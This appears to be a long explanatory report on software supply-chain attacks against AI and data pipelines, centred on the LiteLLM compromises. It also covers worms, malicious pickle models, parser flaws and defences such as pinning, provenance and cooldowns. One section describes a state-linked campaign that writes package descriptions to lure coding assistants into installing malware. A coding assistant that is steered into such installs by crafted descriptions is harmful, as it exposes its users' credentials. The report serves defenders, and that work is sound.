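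LiteLLM says the March versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stopped new downloads. FutureSearch reports 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, and counted 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public logs. PyPI itself reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. None of them explains the difference. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems, which is sensible given that the reported times differ.

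The two download counts differ mainly because FutureSearch and PyPI disagree about when the downloads stopped. FutureSearch's figures work out to about 1,000 downloads a minute, and PyPI's to about 800.

PyPI used its figures to estimate what share of installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, so the malicious versions made up 40 to 50%. FutureSearch's numbers would put the share at about 60%. For the October attack, the same rough calculation gives about 20%. The lower share may mean that more users pinned their versions after March, but the two attacks happened at different hours and the estimates of normal traffic come from different sources.

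### Mini Shai-Hulud

In May an attack spread from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries for web development, to the software of Mistral, a French AI company. On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, they got their code into TanStack's build pipeline through a misconfigured workflow of the same type as Trivy's, then took a short-lived token from the running machine's memory rather than stealing a permanent publishing token. The registry accepted the packages as genuine TanStack releases.

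The malware in this campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, was a worm. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes it to TeamPCP and describes how it stole credentials and then spread to every package it could reach. LiteLLM put the total at more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI.

Malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages appeared about three hours after the TanStack releases. A malicious version of its Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, followed soon after midnight UTC. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure. The npm packages didn't work because they referred to a missing file. The malicious code in the Python package ran on import, but only on Linux, and searched for credentials where they are usually stored. PyPI removed the package after roughly three hours.

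GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's source repository contains neither version 2.4.6 nor any record of its release. Mistral normally published through a protected pipeline, but the upload of 2.4.6 bypassed it. LiteLLM, which sends requests to Mistral's models for many of its users, was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installed the package.

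### Packages for coding assistants

Attackers have also begun to design packages that a coding assistant might choose. The security company ReversingLabs followed one such campaign, PromptMink, for seven months and found more than 60 packages in over 300 versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that the researchers attributed the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state group that targets cryptocurrency developers.

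The campaign spread malware through transitive dependencies. Developers, or their assistants, installed what looked like a useful tool for cryptocurrency projects, and that tool brought in a second package containing the malware. When someone discovered the malicious package, the group could replace it and keep the first package and its reputation.

In February 2026, one of the malicious packages, which posed as a validation tool, was added to the code of an automated trading program. The record of that change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The assistant therefore helped with the change, but it may not have chosen the package, since a developer could have asked for it by name. ReversingLabs' broader interpretation is that attackers now write packages to appeal to assistants. This is plausible, because an assistant that picks packages by their descriptions can be misled by a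 well-written description.

### Old flaws in 52 projects

A package can also be dangerous because of an honest mistake that nobody has fixed. Liu and colleagues, who counted the packages in the 52 open-source language-model projects, also looked up each package in a database run by the security company Snyk and found 890 known flaws. To choose the projects, they started with language models named in a review of 395 papers, searched for the code on GitHub and added well-known models that the review had missed.

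The packages TensorFlow, Django and Ansible together accounted for 71% of these flaws. Developers use TensorFlow to build and train models, Django to build websites and Ansible to manage servers. Researchers look hardest at widely used software, so these packages aren't necessarily the worst written.

In the 33 projects that listed their dependencies in a file, 19.8% of exact versions and 28.5% of version ranges had a known flaw. The paper concludes that ranges increase the risk, but its method overstates the risk from ranges because it counts a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw. An installer would normally pick the newest version, which may be fixed.

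Two of the authors read 914 accepted changes that seemed related to security and found 100 that fixed real vulnerabilities. These came from only nine of the 52 projects, mostly the more popular ones. Of the 100 fixes, 79 included changing the version of a dependency. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but the slowest took 502 days. These delays cover only the projects that made repairs. Most of the 52 had no such repair on record, perhaps because researchers often publish code alongside a paper and then stop maintaining it.

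Updating slowly can protect a project from malicious releases. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and mistralai were public for a few hours at most, so a project that waited 11 days before each update would have avoided them all. But it would also have spent those 11 days with a publicly known flaw.

### The risk from many dependencies

Suppose a pipeline depends on n packages and each has the same chance p of being compromised in a given year. One package gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the packages are independent, so that trouble with one says nothing about the others, all of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

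1 − (1 − p)^n

For 300 packages and p = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, the chance that all stay safe for a year is 0.9995^300, or about 0.86. The chance that at least one turns malicious is therefore about 14%. With 150 packages it would be 7%, and with 1,000 it would be 39%. These inputs are illustrative, and p actually varies by package and by year. The results also don't account for whether the pipeline installs the bad version, which depends on whether anyone runs the installer during the hours when that version is public.

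The assumption of independence fails when one compromise leads to another. In March, the attackers got LiteLLM's token through Trivy, and the npm worm used each token it stole to publish malicious versions of every package that the token covered. In an extreme case, the 300 packages would form 30 groups of ten, and an attacker who got into one package would always get the other nine in its group. Each package would still have a risk of 0.0005, but with only 30 independent groups, the risk of at least one compromise would fall to about 1.5%. The average would still be 0.15 compromised packages a year, but compromises would happen in fewer years and affect at least ten packages each time.

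The formula also leaves out software that is not on the list. A company that counted the packages in its own pipeline would have included LiteLLM but not Trivy, which ran only on LiteLLM's build machines.

The assumption that packages are compromised independently is most misleading just after an attack, because it implies that the remaining packages are as safe as they were the day before. By March 20, when Aqua published its guidance, attackers had probably stolen the publishing token of any project that had run the malicious Trivy where it could access one. That project's users had far more than a one in 2,000 chance of receiving a malicious update.

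## Securing how packages are built, published and installed

Before a team installs a package, it can check whether the file has changed since it was last used, who published it and which source code it came from. None of these checks shows that the code is harmless. LiteLLM adopted several of them after the March 2026 attack, but in October an attacker still published a malicious version through its official release process.

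### Pinning and inventories

The strictest form of pinning records each file's version and its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In hash-checking mode, pip computes the hash of every file it downloads and rejects any that doesn't match a recorded hash.

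A version label alone is a weaker guarantee than a hash, because someone may be able to attach the label to different code. The March attacker did this to Trivy by moving its tags. Build pipelines that identified Trivy's action by commit hash would have kept running the old code.

PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a file, but a release can contain several files for different kinds of computer. LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious October version, had seven. A thief with a publishing token could therefore add a file to an old, trusted version, and an installer might choose it because it suits the machine better than the original. PyPI now refuses new files for any release older than 14 days. This also stops maintainers from adding builds for a new version of Python to an old release, and a thief can still add files to newer releases. Checking hashes protects a team whether the release is old or new.

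A hash can't show that the file was safe when the team recorded it. Anyone who first pinned LiteLLM at noon UTC on October 21 would have recorded the hash of the malicious file, and the installer would then have accepted it as correct. Pinning also protects only the software on the list. LiteLLM pinned the Python packages in its official Docker image in March, but not the copy of Trivy in its build pipeline.

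A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product and their versions. It helps a company respond to an attack but does not block one. After somebody announces an attack, a company with SBOMs for all its systems can look up which ones contain LiteLLM 1.107.0 without asking every team.

An inventory of a finished product usually leaves out the tools that built it, so Trivy would not have appeared in the inventories of LiteLLM's users. An inventory can also miss software that was present only briefly. If a build machine downloads a malicious package for one job and the operator then wipes the machine, an inventory made the next day will not list the package, even though the attacker already has the machine's keys.

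### Publishing without a permanent token

Trusted Publishing removes the need for a permanent token like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement against the maintainer's registration and issues a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes. About 45,000 projects had adopted the system by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

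With this arrangement, there is no publishing token for a compromised scanner in an earlier step of the pipeline to steal and use days later. The project must also delete its old tokens and protect any other route to the registry, since an attacker can bypass a protected pipeline, as happened to Mistral.

PyPI can check that a request comes from the registered workflow, but not whether the workflow is doing what its owners intended. The TanStack attackers exploited this in May by stealing a short-lived token from inside the genuine pipeline. Trusted Publishing also makes a project dependent on the registry's implementation, and npm's version had a flaw in 2026.

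### Signatures, provenance and the SLSA levels

A publisher signs a package by using a private key to compute a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. This check detects a file altered on a download site, but not malware that the publisher's own system signed. A thief who copies the private key can sign any file.

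Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal. The signing service checks the workflow's identity, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Someone who controls the workflow can still obtain a valid signature, but it will appear in the log.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which build system produced a file, from which repository and commit, and with which instructions, so it contains more information than a plain signature. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard, grades how hard such a record is to forge.

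| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changing the package after the build |
| 3 | Builds isolated from one another, with signing secrets out of reach of the project's own build steps | Forging the record from inside a build, or tampering with someone else's build |

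A Level 3 package can still contain malware, because these levels describe how the package was built. If an attacker changes the source code or the build instructions beforehand, the service will produce an accurate, properly signed record of a malicious package. The bad TanStack packages came out of TanStack's real pipeline, so a record naming that pipeline would have been accurate. SLSA has a separate source track that covers the code's history and the review of changes.

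Provenance also helps only users who compare it with what they expect. That comparison would have been easy in March, when the newest version tagged on LiteLLM's GitHub page was 1.82.6 but PyPI was offering 1.82.8 (FutureSearch, 2026). An installer that required a record linking each package to the official repository would have rejected both malicious versions, because the attackers had uploaded them by hand.

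### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then rebuild the package on separate machines and compare hashes. If one machine has added something, its hash will differ, so users don't have to take the build system's record on trust.

Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a tool writing the current time into the file or listing its contents in an order that varies between machines. Developers have to remove all such differences before a mismatch becomes a useful warning. Matching hashes show only that the package corresponds to its source code. If a maintainer has hidden malicious code in the source, every rebuild will contain it and the hashes will still match.

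A deeper problem arises when everyone who rebuilds the package uses the same tools. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. The lecture is about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run.

Thompson imagined changing a compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker into any account. The login program's source code would look clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the change.

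So Thompson added another change. Compilers are often written in the language they compile, and an older version compiles each new one. He made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. The attacker needs to compile this version only once and can then restore the original source code. From then on, the corrupted compiler turns the clean source code into another corrupted compiler, and reading every line of that source code would not reveal the secret password.

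Independent rebuilds with that compiler would all produce the same wrong result. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not create themselves, and pointed out that the same trick could work at lower levels, including in hardware.

David Wheeler developed a way to detect the attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs another compiler that can handle the same source code. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s and the other compiler T, and write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. The check starts from a compiler that reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A. It then has two steps and a comparison:

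X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

Is Y identical to A?

X will usually differ from A, because T translates the same source code into different instructions. But if neither compiler has been tampered with, X and A are two translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. That means X(s) = A(s), and therefore Y = A.

Now suppose A contains Thompson's trick. A still reproduces itself, so A(s) = A and compiling it again doesn't reveal the trick. But T does not contain the trick, so X and Y are both clean. Y therefore differs from A, and comparing the two exposes the tampering.

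T only has to be free of tricks that affect this particular source code. It can be a poor compiler, or even a malicious one in other respects. An attacker must therefore corrupt both compilers in matching ways to defeat the check, and a defender can repeat the check with a third compiler. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a very widely used compiler. The method requires reproducible builds and a test computer that does not falsify the result.

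If independent people build a program with different tools and get the same result, that is fairly strong evidence that the program matches its source code. For a data team, the source code is often the weaker point, since few people read all of the packages their pipeline installs. The attackers of 2026 also didn't need anything as elaborate as Thompson's compiler.

### LiteLLM's hardening after March

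LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions after the March attack and rebuilt its release process. Version 1.83.0 was the first release from the new pipeline, according to LiteLLM. The plan that Dholakia and Jaff presented put unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer access the publishing credentials. The plan also replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

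IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report on the October attack, lists further changes. LiteLLM ran its releases through a private repository and used Trusted Publishing. It also signed its Docker images and made their tags immutable, so that nobody could move an existing tag to a different image. Only one account could publish, and it worked only on a particular laptop in the office.

According to LiteLLM, the company also hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and began paying outside researchers who reported flaws. On September 8 it announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of how a company's security controls worked over a period.

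These changes addressed the March attack well. A malicious scanner would have run in the wrong environment, with no permanent PyPI token to steal. The October attacker, however, got in through a system that the release process did not appear to depend on.

### The October attack

Jensen and Wang's root-cause analysis, published on October 23, starts with the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental program for running AI agents. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which quotes the analysis, reports that on May 27 someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to one deployment of the platform. LiteLLM's team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but did not revoke the master key. Martin reports that the team also removed the file, but removing a file does not delete copies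 that other people have already made.

The platform used a GitHub token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. A token for an automated account with access to a few repositories would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given the platform a personal token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, with the owner's full access. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave control of every LiteLLM repository.

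The attacker then added build jobs that collected secrets, including similar tokens belonging to two engineers. Isolating the publishing step could not prevent this, because an owner can create new jobs. The short-lived PyPI credentials didn't help either, because the stolen tokens were for GitHub and still worked.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. IT-Administrator says the change was meant to let two engineers send bug fixes to customers every day. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company as saying it wanted "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases". The attacker held two engineers' tokens and so could both start a release and approve it.

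On October 21 the attacker used the owner's token to turn off branch protection, a GitHub setting that prevents people from rewriting important code without review. The attacker then replaced the release workflow with one that fetched its source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM's pipeline built the package, signed the images and published everything in the usual way. The source code tagged as 1.107.0 in the real repository contained no malware.

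| Control | What happened to it in October |
|---|---|
| Publishing only from the office laptop | LiteLLM switched it off for convenience a few days earlier |
| Branch protection | The attacker switched it off with the owner's token |
| Revoking exposed keys | LiteLLM started but did not finish |
| Approval by another person | It ran, but the attacker controlled both accounts |
| Trusted Publishing | It ran, and PyPI correctly recognised LiteLLM's pipeline |
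| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Immutable Docker tags | They had no effect, because the attacker released a new version |

The controls in the last four rows didn't stop the attack, but each did what its designers had promised. For example, Trusted Publishing correctly confirmed that the upload came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

It's harder to say whether the laptop rule would have saved LiteLLM. The attacker had held the owner's token since October 10 and released the malware within days of the change, which suggests the rule had been an obstacle. But an owner who could turn off branch protection might have found a way to change the approval rule too. Revoking the master key in May would have taken a few minutes and would almost certainly have stopped this attack.

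LiteLLM first gave a different public explanation. On October 21 it believed that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal deployment of its gateway, Help Net Security reported at the time. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, sometimes put an engineer's GitHub token into a response, and the gateway could have logged it. LiteLLM suspected that a recently fixed software flaw had let the attacker in. Two days later the company called parts of its early updates inaccurate or incomplete and made the new analysis its definitive account. That account still includes the use of the stolen tokens to push and approve the release, which *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported before the correction.

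A provenance check could have caught the malicious release. According to Help Net Security, the Docker image's build records listed the repository with the extra hyphen as its source. A system that accepted only images built from BerriAI/litellm would have rejected it automatically, though a person skimming the record might well have missed the hyphen. An independent rebuild from the tagged source code would also have given a different result, if LiteLLM's builds were reproducible and someone ran the comparison before installing.

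The September audit report did not affect the exposed key, which by then had worked for more than three months. An auditor may not have looked at an experimental platform. Hardening is often limited in this way because a company protects the systems it considers part of its release process, while an attacker looks for any account that can change them.

### What LiteLLM changed next

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23 and said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. On October 30, in *What we are changing after October 21*, it acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version and that the hardening after March had not prevented this. Three days later it announced a different release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, according to its list of posts. Such a version normally receives fixes without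 frequent new features, so customers have less need for the daily releases that led the company to loosen its rules.

From November 15, LiteLLM signed its releases without a stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) includes a command for checking that an image's signature came from a particular release workflow on the project's main branch. This check would catch a thief who signs images elsewhere with a copied key, but not necessarily a repeat of what happened in October, because someone who rewrites the workflow on that branch can get a signature with the same identity. Users also need to check which source code went into the image.

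### Waiting before installing

A cooldown makes the installer ignore new versions until they have been public for a set time. It doesn't check whether a release is genuine, but it gives people time to find and remove bad ones. For example, the Python installer uv can ignore files uploaded after a chosen date, and pnpm, a JavaScript installer, can require versions to be a minimum age.

The malicious October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Accounts of how long the March versions were there range from 40 minutes to two and a half hours. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided all of them, as well as the malicious Mistral package.

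A cooldown rule has to cover every way a team gets software. A team with a one-day cooldown on Python packages could still have received the October malware by starting the Docker image tagged "latest".

Some attacks go undetected for much longer than a day. In February 2024, a maintainer who had spent years gaining the trust of the xz project, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, released a version containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later while investigating why logins had become slightly slow, so even a 30-day cooldown would have let that version through.

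If everyone waits to install new releases, there may be nobody left to notice a malicious one. The March attack gives this worry some support. In FutureSearch's account, an engineer's laptop froze after the coding program Cursor started a tool that needed LiteLLM. The installer had fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. The engineer investigated with Claude Code and got PyPI to quarantine the package. With a one-day cooldown, the laptop would not have frozen, and the malware would probably have stayed on PyPI longer.

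Several security companies spotted the October attack within six minutes of publication, without relying on a report from an affected user, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). These companies download new packages to examine them and have no reason to observe a cooldown, so ordinary users can wait while the companies scan new releases.

Scanners find some attacks more easily than others. The October attacker added startup files to the package, which releases rarely contain. A few altered lines that look like a programming mistake would be much harder to recognise. An attacker who knows that most users wait a day can also write code that does nothing during that day. This might fool a scanner that runs the package, though not one that examines the code closely.

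Detection was also much faster than removal. The malicious package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after the first warnings. Socket published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) at 13:41 UTC, but one Docker registry kept serving the compromised images until 14:20. A cooldown helps because it covers the time people need to confirm a report and act on it.

### Security fixes that can't wait

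The same delay also applies to security fixes. Attackers may exploit a flaw within days of its becoming public, and a team remains exposed while it waits for the fixed version to reach the required age.

The cooldown starts when the fixed version is released. If attacks begin before it ends, a team that would otherwise have updated immediately is exposed for the rest of the cooldown. For example, if the first attacks come three days after the release, a seven-day cooldown adds four days of exposure and a one-day cooldown adds none.

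The date a cooldown starts affects how soon a team can install a security fix. Suppose a project releases a fix on Monday and announces the flaw on Thursday. A one-day cooldown that starts at release ends on Tuesday, so the team can install the fix as soon as it learns of the flaw. If the team starts counting on Thursday, it waits until Friday for no benefit. LiteLLM put its fix for CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how its gateway checked keys, in a stable release before it published the security advisory.

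Many teams would stay exposed just as long without a cooldown, because they are slow to install updates anyway. About half of the dependency updates that Liu and colleagues timed took longer than 11 days, so a one-day cooldown would have ended long before anyone tried to install them.

Teams that update quickly could exempt security fixes from the cooldown, but the installer would then need a reliable way to recognise them. If it relies on the publisher's description, an attacker can label a malicious release an urgent security fix. A separate advisory database is safer because the attacker would also have to deceive its editors.

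The exemption should also name an exact version. LiteLLM's advisory for CVE-2026-42208 lists the fixed versions as 1.83.7 "and later". An installer that exempted that whole range would have let through the October malware, in version 1.107.0, without delay. Exempting only 1.83.7 would have allowed the fix and kept the cooldown for every later version.

When a project releases a fix before announcing the flaw, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what was wrong. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this so easy that attackers can immediately use a public fix to plan an attack. In late October it therefore announced a private registry, which became available on November 12. For the most severe flaws, it plans to give organisations the fix there first and publish the code and the advisory later.

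Organisations with access to the private registry gain time to update before the flaw becomes public. Everyone else runs vulnerable software for longer without knowing it, and has to hurry once the fix appears. The plan depends on the recipients keeping the fix secret. An attacker who becomes a customer, or breaks into one, can find the flaw by comparing the private version with the public one while most users have no fix to install. Private packages may also be missed by the outside scanners that found the October malware quickly. So the plan is reasonable when the flaw is severe and the wait is a few days, but it gets riskier as more organisations join and the wait grows.

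Hurried updates can also cause harm, because new versions sometimes break things. In July, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 interfered with the reuse of earlier input for some Claude Code users, and the affected teams' daily spending rose two to three times. Version 1.91.2 fixed the problem. A cooldown helps less with such bugs than with malware, because registries remove malicious versions before the wait ends but usually leave buggy ones available. A team with a strict seven-day delay might have met the same bug a week later, then waited another week for the fix.

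Teams that need a fix within hours can first install it on a separate machine that handles test documents and holds no valuable credentials. A malicious version could steal little there, and a broken one would not disrupt important work.

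## Files that run an attacker's code when they are read

Even when a team installs the parser it intended to, a flaw in that parser may let a malicious file take control of the machine. Hashes, signatures and cooldowns don't help, because the attacker only supplies a document, image or model for the parser to open.

Parsers are unusually exposed to such attacks, since anyone who runs a website or can upload a file can influence what they read. Many formats are also decades old and have grown very large. FFmpeg, an open-source library for processing video, has decoders for hundreds of video and audio formats, according to JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026). A PDF can contain fonts, compressed images, XML forms and JavaScript, so software that reads PDFs needs code for several other formats too. A parser also usually runs with the full rights of its user account.

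### Memory errors in video, image and font software

Much of this software is in C or C++, languages that make the programmer responsible for reserving memory and staying within it. A parser often uses numbers in the file to calculate how much memory to reserve. If those numbers are inconsistent and no check catches this, the parser can write past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite other data. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who chooses the file's bytes carefully can sometimes make it run their code.

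PixelSmash, which the security company JFrog disclosed in June 2026, is an error of this kind in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a video editing format. FFmpeg rounds the height of the colour layer one way when it reserves memory and another way when it fills that memory. For some video heights, it writes one row too many, with contents taken from the file. JFrog used a 50 KB video to run code on Jellyfin, a media server. JFrog lists vLLM, a program for running language models, among the affected software.

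According to Clubic's *Le logiciel invisible derrière YouTube, VLC, Netflix et vos serveurs médias*, running code this way requires either a second flaw or a machine with address randomisation turned off. Address randomisation is a standard defence that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses. For most pipelines, a crash was therefore more likely than code execution. Clubic knew of no real attacks, and FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixed the error.

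Such mistakes can survive years of testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic's AI model found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice yet". FFmpeg numbered slices from zero and set no upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one was also numbered 65,535. The decoder then treated a position outside the picture as part of that slice and wrote outside its memory.

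The flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), automated testing tools called fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times without revealing it. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of randomly altered files. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so a random change is very unlikely to produce a frame with 65,536. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use the flaw to do more than crash FFmpeg.

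Document software has similar problems. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. The list includes twelve CVE records for LibreOffice, the office suite that Unstructured uses for Microsoft Office files. All twelve are rated medium severity, and two concern fonts and two concern PDFs. The list also includes the image libraries ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR, and the antivirus scanner ClamAV. Scanning every upload for viruses therefore adds another parser, which opens each file before the others do.

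### An attachment's name in Unstructured

A file's name can be as dangerous as its contents. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-64712, in how Unstructured handled emails saved from Microsoft Outlook. To extract text from an attachment, the library first saved it in a temporary folder. It built the path by joining the folder's name to the attachment's original name, which the sender chose.

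In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above this one". An attacker could put them in an attachment's name to make Unstructured write the attachment outside the temporary folder, in a location the attacker chose. Because the attacker also controlled the attachment's contents, they could, for example, overwrite the file that lists which SSH keys may log in and get permanent access to the machine.

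The attack worked only if the program calling Unstructured had set `process_attachments=True`, according to OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026). The account running the library also needed permission to write to the target location. Version 0.18.18 fixed the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected. Teams that couldn't update immediately could turn the setting off or check attachment names first.

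The severity score of 9.8 out of 10 doesn't measure how many pipelines were open to attack. Attias, of the security company Cyera, says that 87% of Fortune 1000 companies use Unstructured and that LangChain and LlamaIndex call it internally. He doesn't estimate how many of these users processed attachments from strangers.

Unstructured released the fix on November 7, 2025, nine days after Attias reported the flaw, but didn't publish the details until February 3, 2026. It was waiting for large customers to update the copies on their own servers. During those 88 days, everyone else could install the fix but had no particular reason to hurry, and an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix. Unstructured published the details only after Attias told the company he would go public on February 8.

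Drupal's October security notice *Ffmpeg Image Toolkit* (2026) describes a related mistake in an add-on for its website software. The add-on passed the names of uploaded images to FFmpeg without cleaning them properly, so anyone allowed to upload images might have been able to run code on the server. A pipeline can avoid both problems by giving each file a unique random name and keeping the original name only as a label in a database.

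### XML entities in Apache Tika

XML, a text format for structured data, lets an author define an entity, a short name that stands for a longer piece of text. An external entity takes its text from elsewhere, such as a web address or a file on the computer that reads the document. A parser that loads external entities in a stranger's document may copy a private file into its output. In a retrieval system, that output goes into the vector store, so an attacker who can use the assistant may be able to get the private text by asking for it. The parser may also contact servers inside the company's network that the attacker can't reach directly.

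Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many file types, had this flaw. A PDF can contain a form in an XML format called XFA, and Tika followed external entities in such forms. The project first announced the flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-54988 and named the PDF module as the affected package.

That notice was incomplete. On December 4, Allison (2025) explained in *CVE-2025-66516* that the attack came in through the PDF module but the faulty code was in tika-core. Anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable and needed tika-core 3.2.2 or later. The first notice also didn't mention that in Tika's 1.x releases the PDF parser was in a different package, tika-parsers.

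For more than three months, a tool that compared a company's installed packages with the first notice could have wrongly reported that the company was safe. An inventory of dependencies is only as useful as the notices it's checked against, and flaws often span more than one package, as this one did. After a security notice, it's safer to update all of a project's packages to the same release than to update only the one the notice names.

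### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, can run code when a file is loaded. This is by design, unlike the flaws above, which are mistakes that developers can fix. Data pipelines often load models that strangers have published, such as embedding models or classifiers that filter documents, and many of these models use pickle.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Most build ordinary things such as numbers and lists, but others fetch a function by name from any installed Python package and call it with values stored in the file. Legitimate models need this because rebuilding a complex object can mean calling the function that creates it. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands, which then run when the file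 is deserialized, before anyone has used the model.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, prevents model files from running an attacker's code when they are read. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a safetensors file as a simple header followed by the model's tensors, which are its arrays of numbers. The file contains no functions or instructions for building objects, so the loader has nothing to execute.

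Safetensors files also leave out the code that uses the numbers. For common kinds of model, that code is part of a library the user already has. For unusual ones, the model's page may supply its own Python files, which the Transformers library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. An attacker who persuades someone to turn on that setting can run code on their machine without using pickle.

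Estimates of how widely safetensors is used differ, probably because they cover different sets of models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* reports that only 6.6% of models had adopted the format. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle in only 929 of them (9.3%). Their sample left out old and rarely used models, most of which have probably stayed in older formats. Pickle files still reach many people, and the most popular one had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

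### Dataset loading scripts

Datasets on Hugging Face could also include a Python script, written by the dataset's author, that fetched and arranged the data. Hugging Face's `datasets` library ran this script on the user's machine, which gave a stranger's code full access to the user's account. MalHug, a research scanner, found nine malicious dataset scripts and 91 malicious models.

Hugging Face removed this feature in stages. From version 2.20 of the library, released in June 2024, users had to set `trust_remote_code=True` to run a script. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, stopped supporting scripts. Authors now publish the data itself, often in Parquet, a table format that contains no programs. A project that pins an older version of the library can still run old scripts if its code allows them.

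### How well scanners find malicious models

Hugging Face scans uploaded models and shows a safety label beside them. Most scanners read the file without running it and look for the names of dangerous functions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares four such scanners with the paper's own tool, ModelShield, which runs the model and monitors what it does. The middle columns of the table come from a test set with known answers. The last column covers 41 malicious models that ModelShield found among 145,000 recent uploads to three public sites.

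| Scanner | Malicious files found, of 84 | Harmless files wrongly flagged, of 252 | Share of the 41 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% |

ModelShield's 100% means little, because the 41 are the models it found, and nobody knows how many it missed. The column is more useful for judging the other tools. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, did well on the test set but missed almost half of the malicious models in real uploads. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days it was online before ModelShield detected it.

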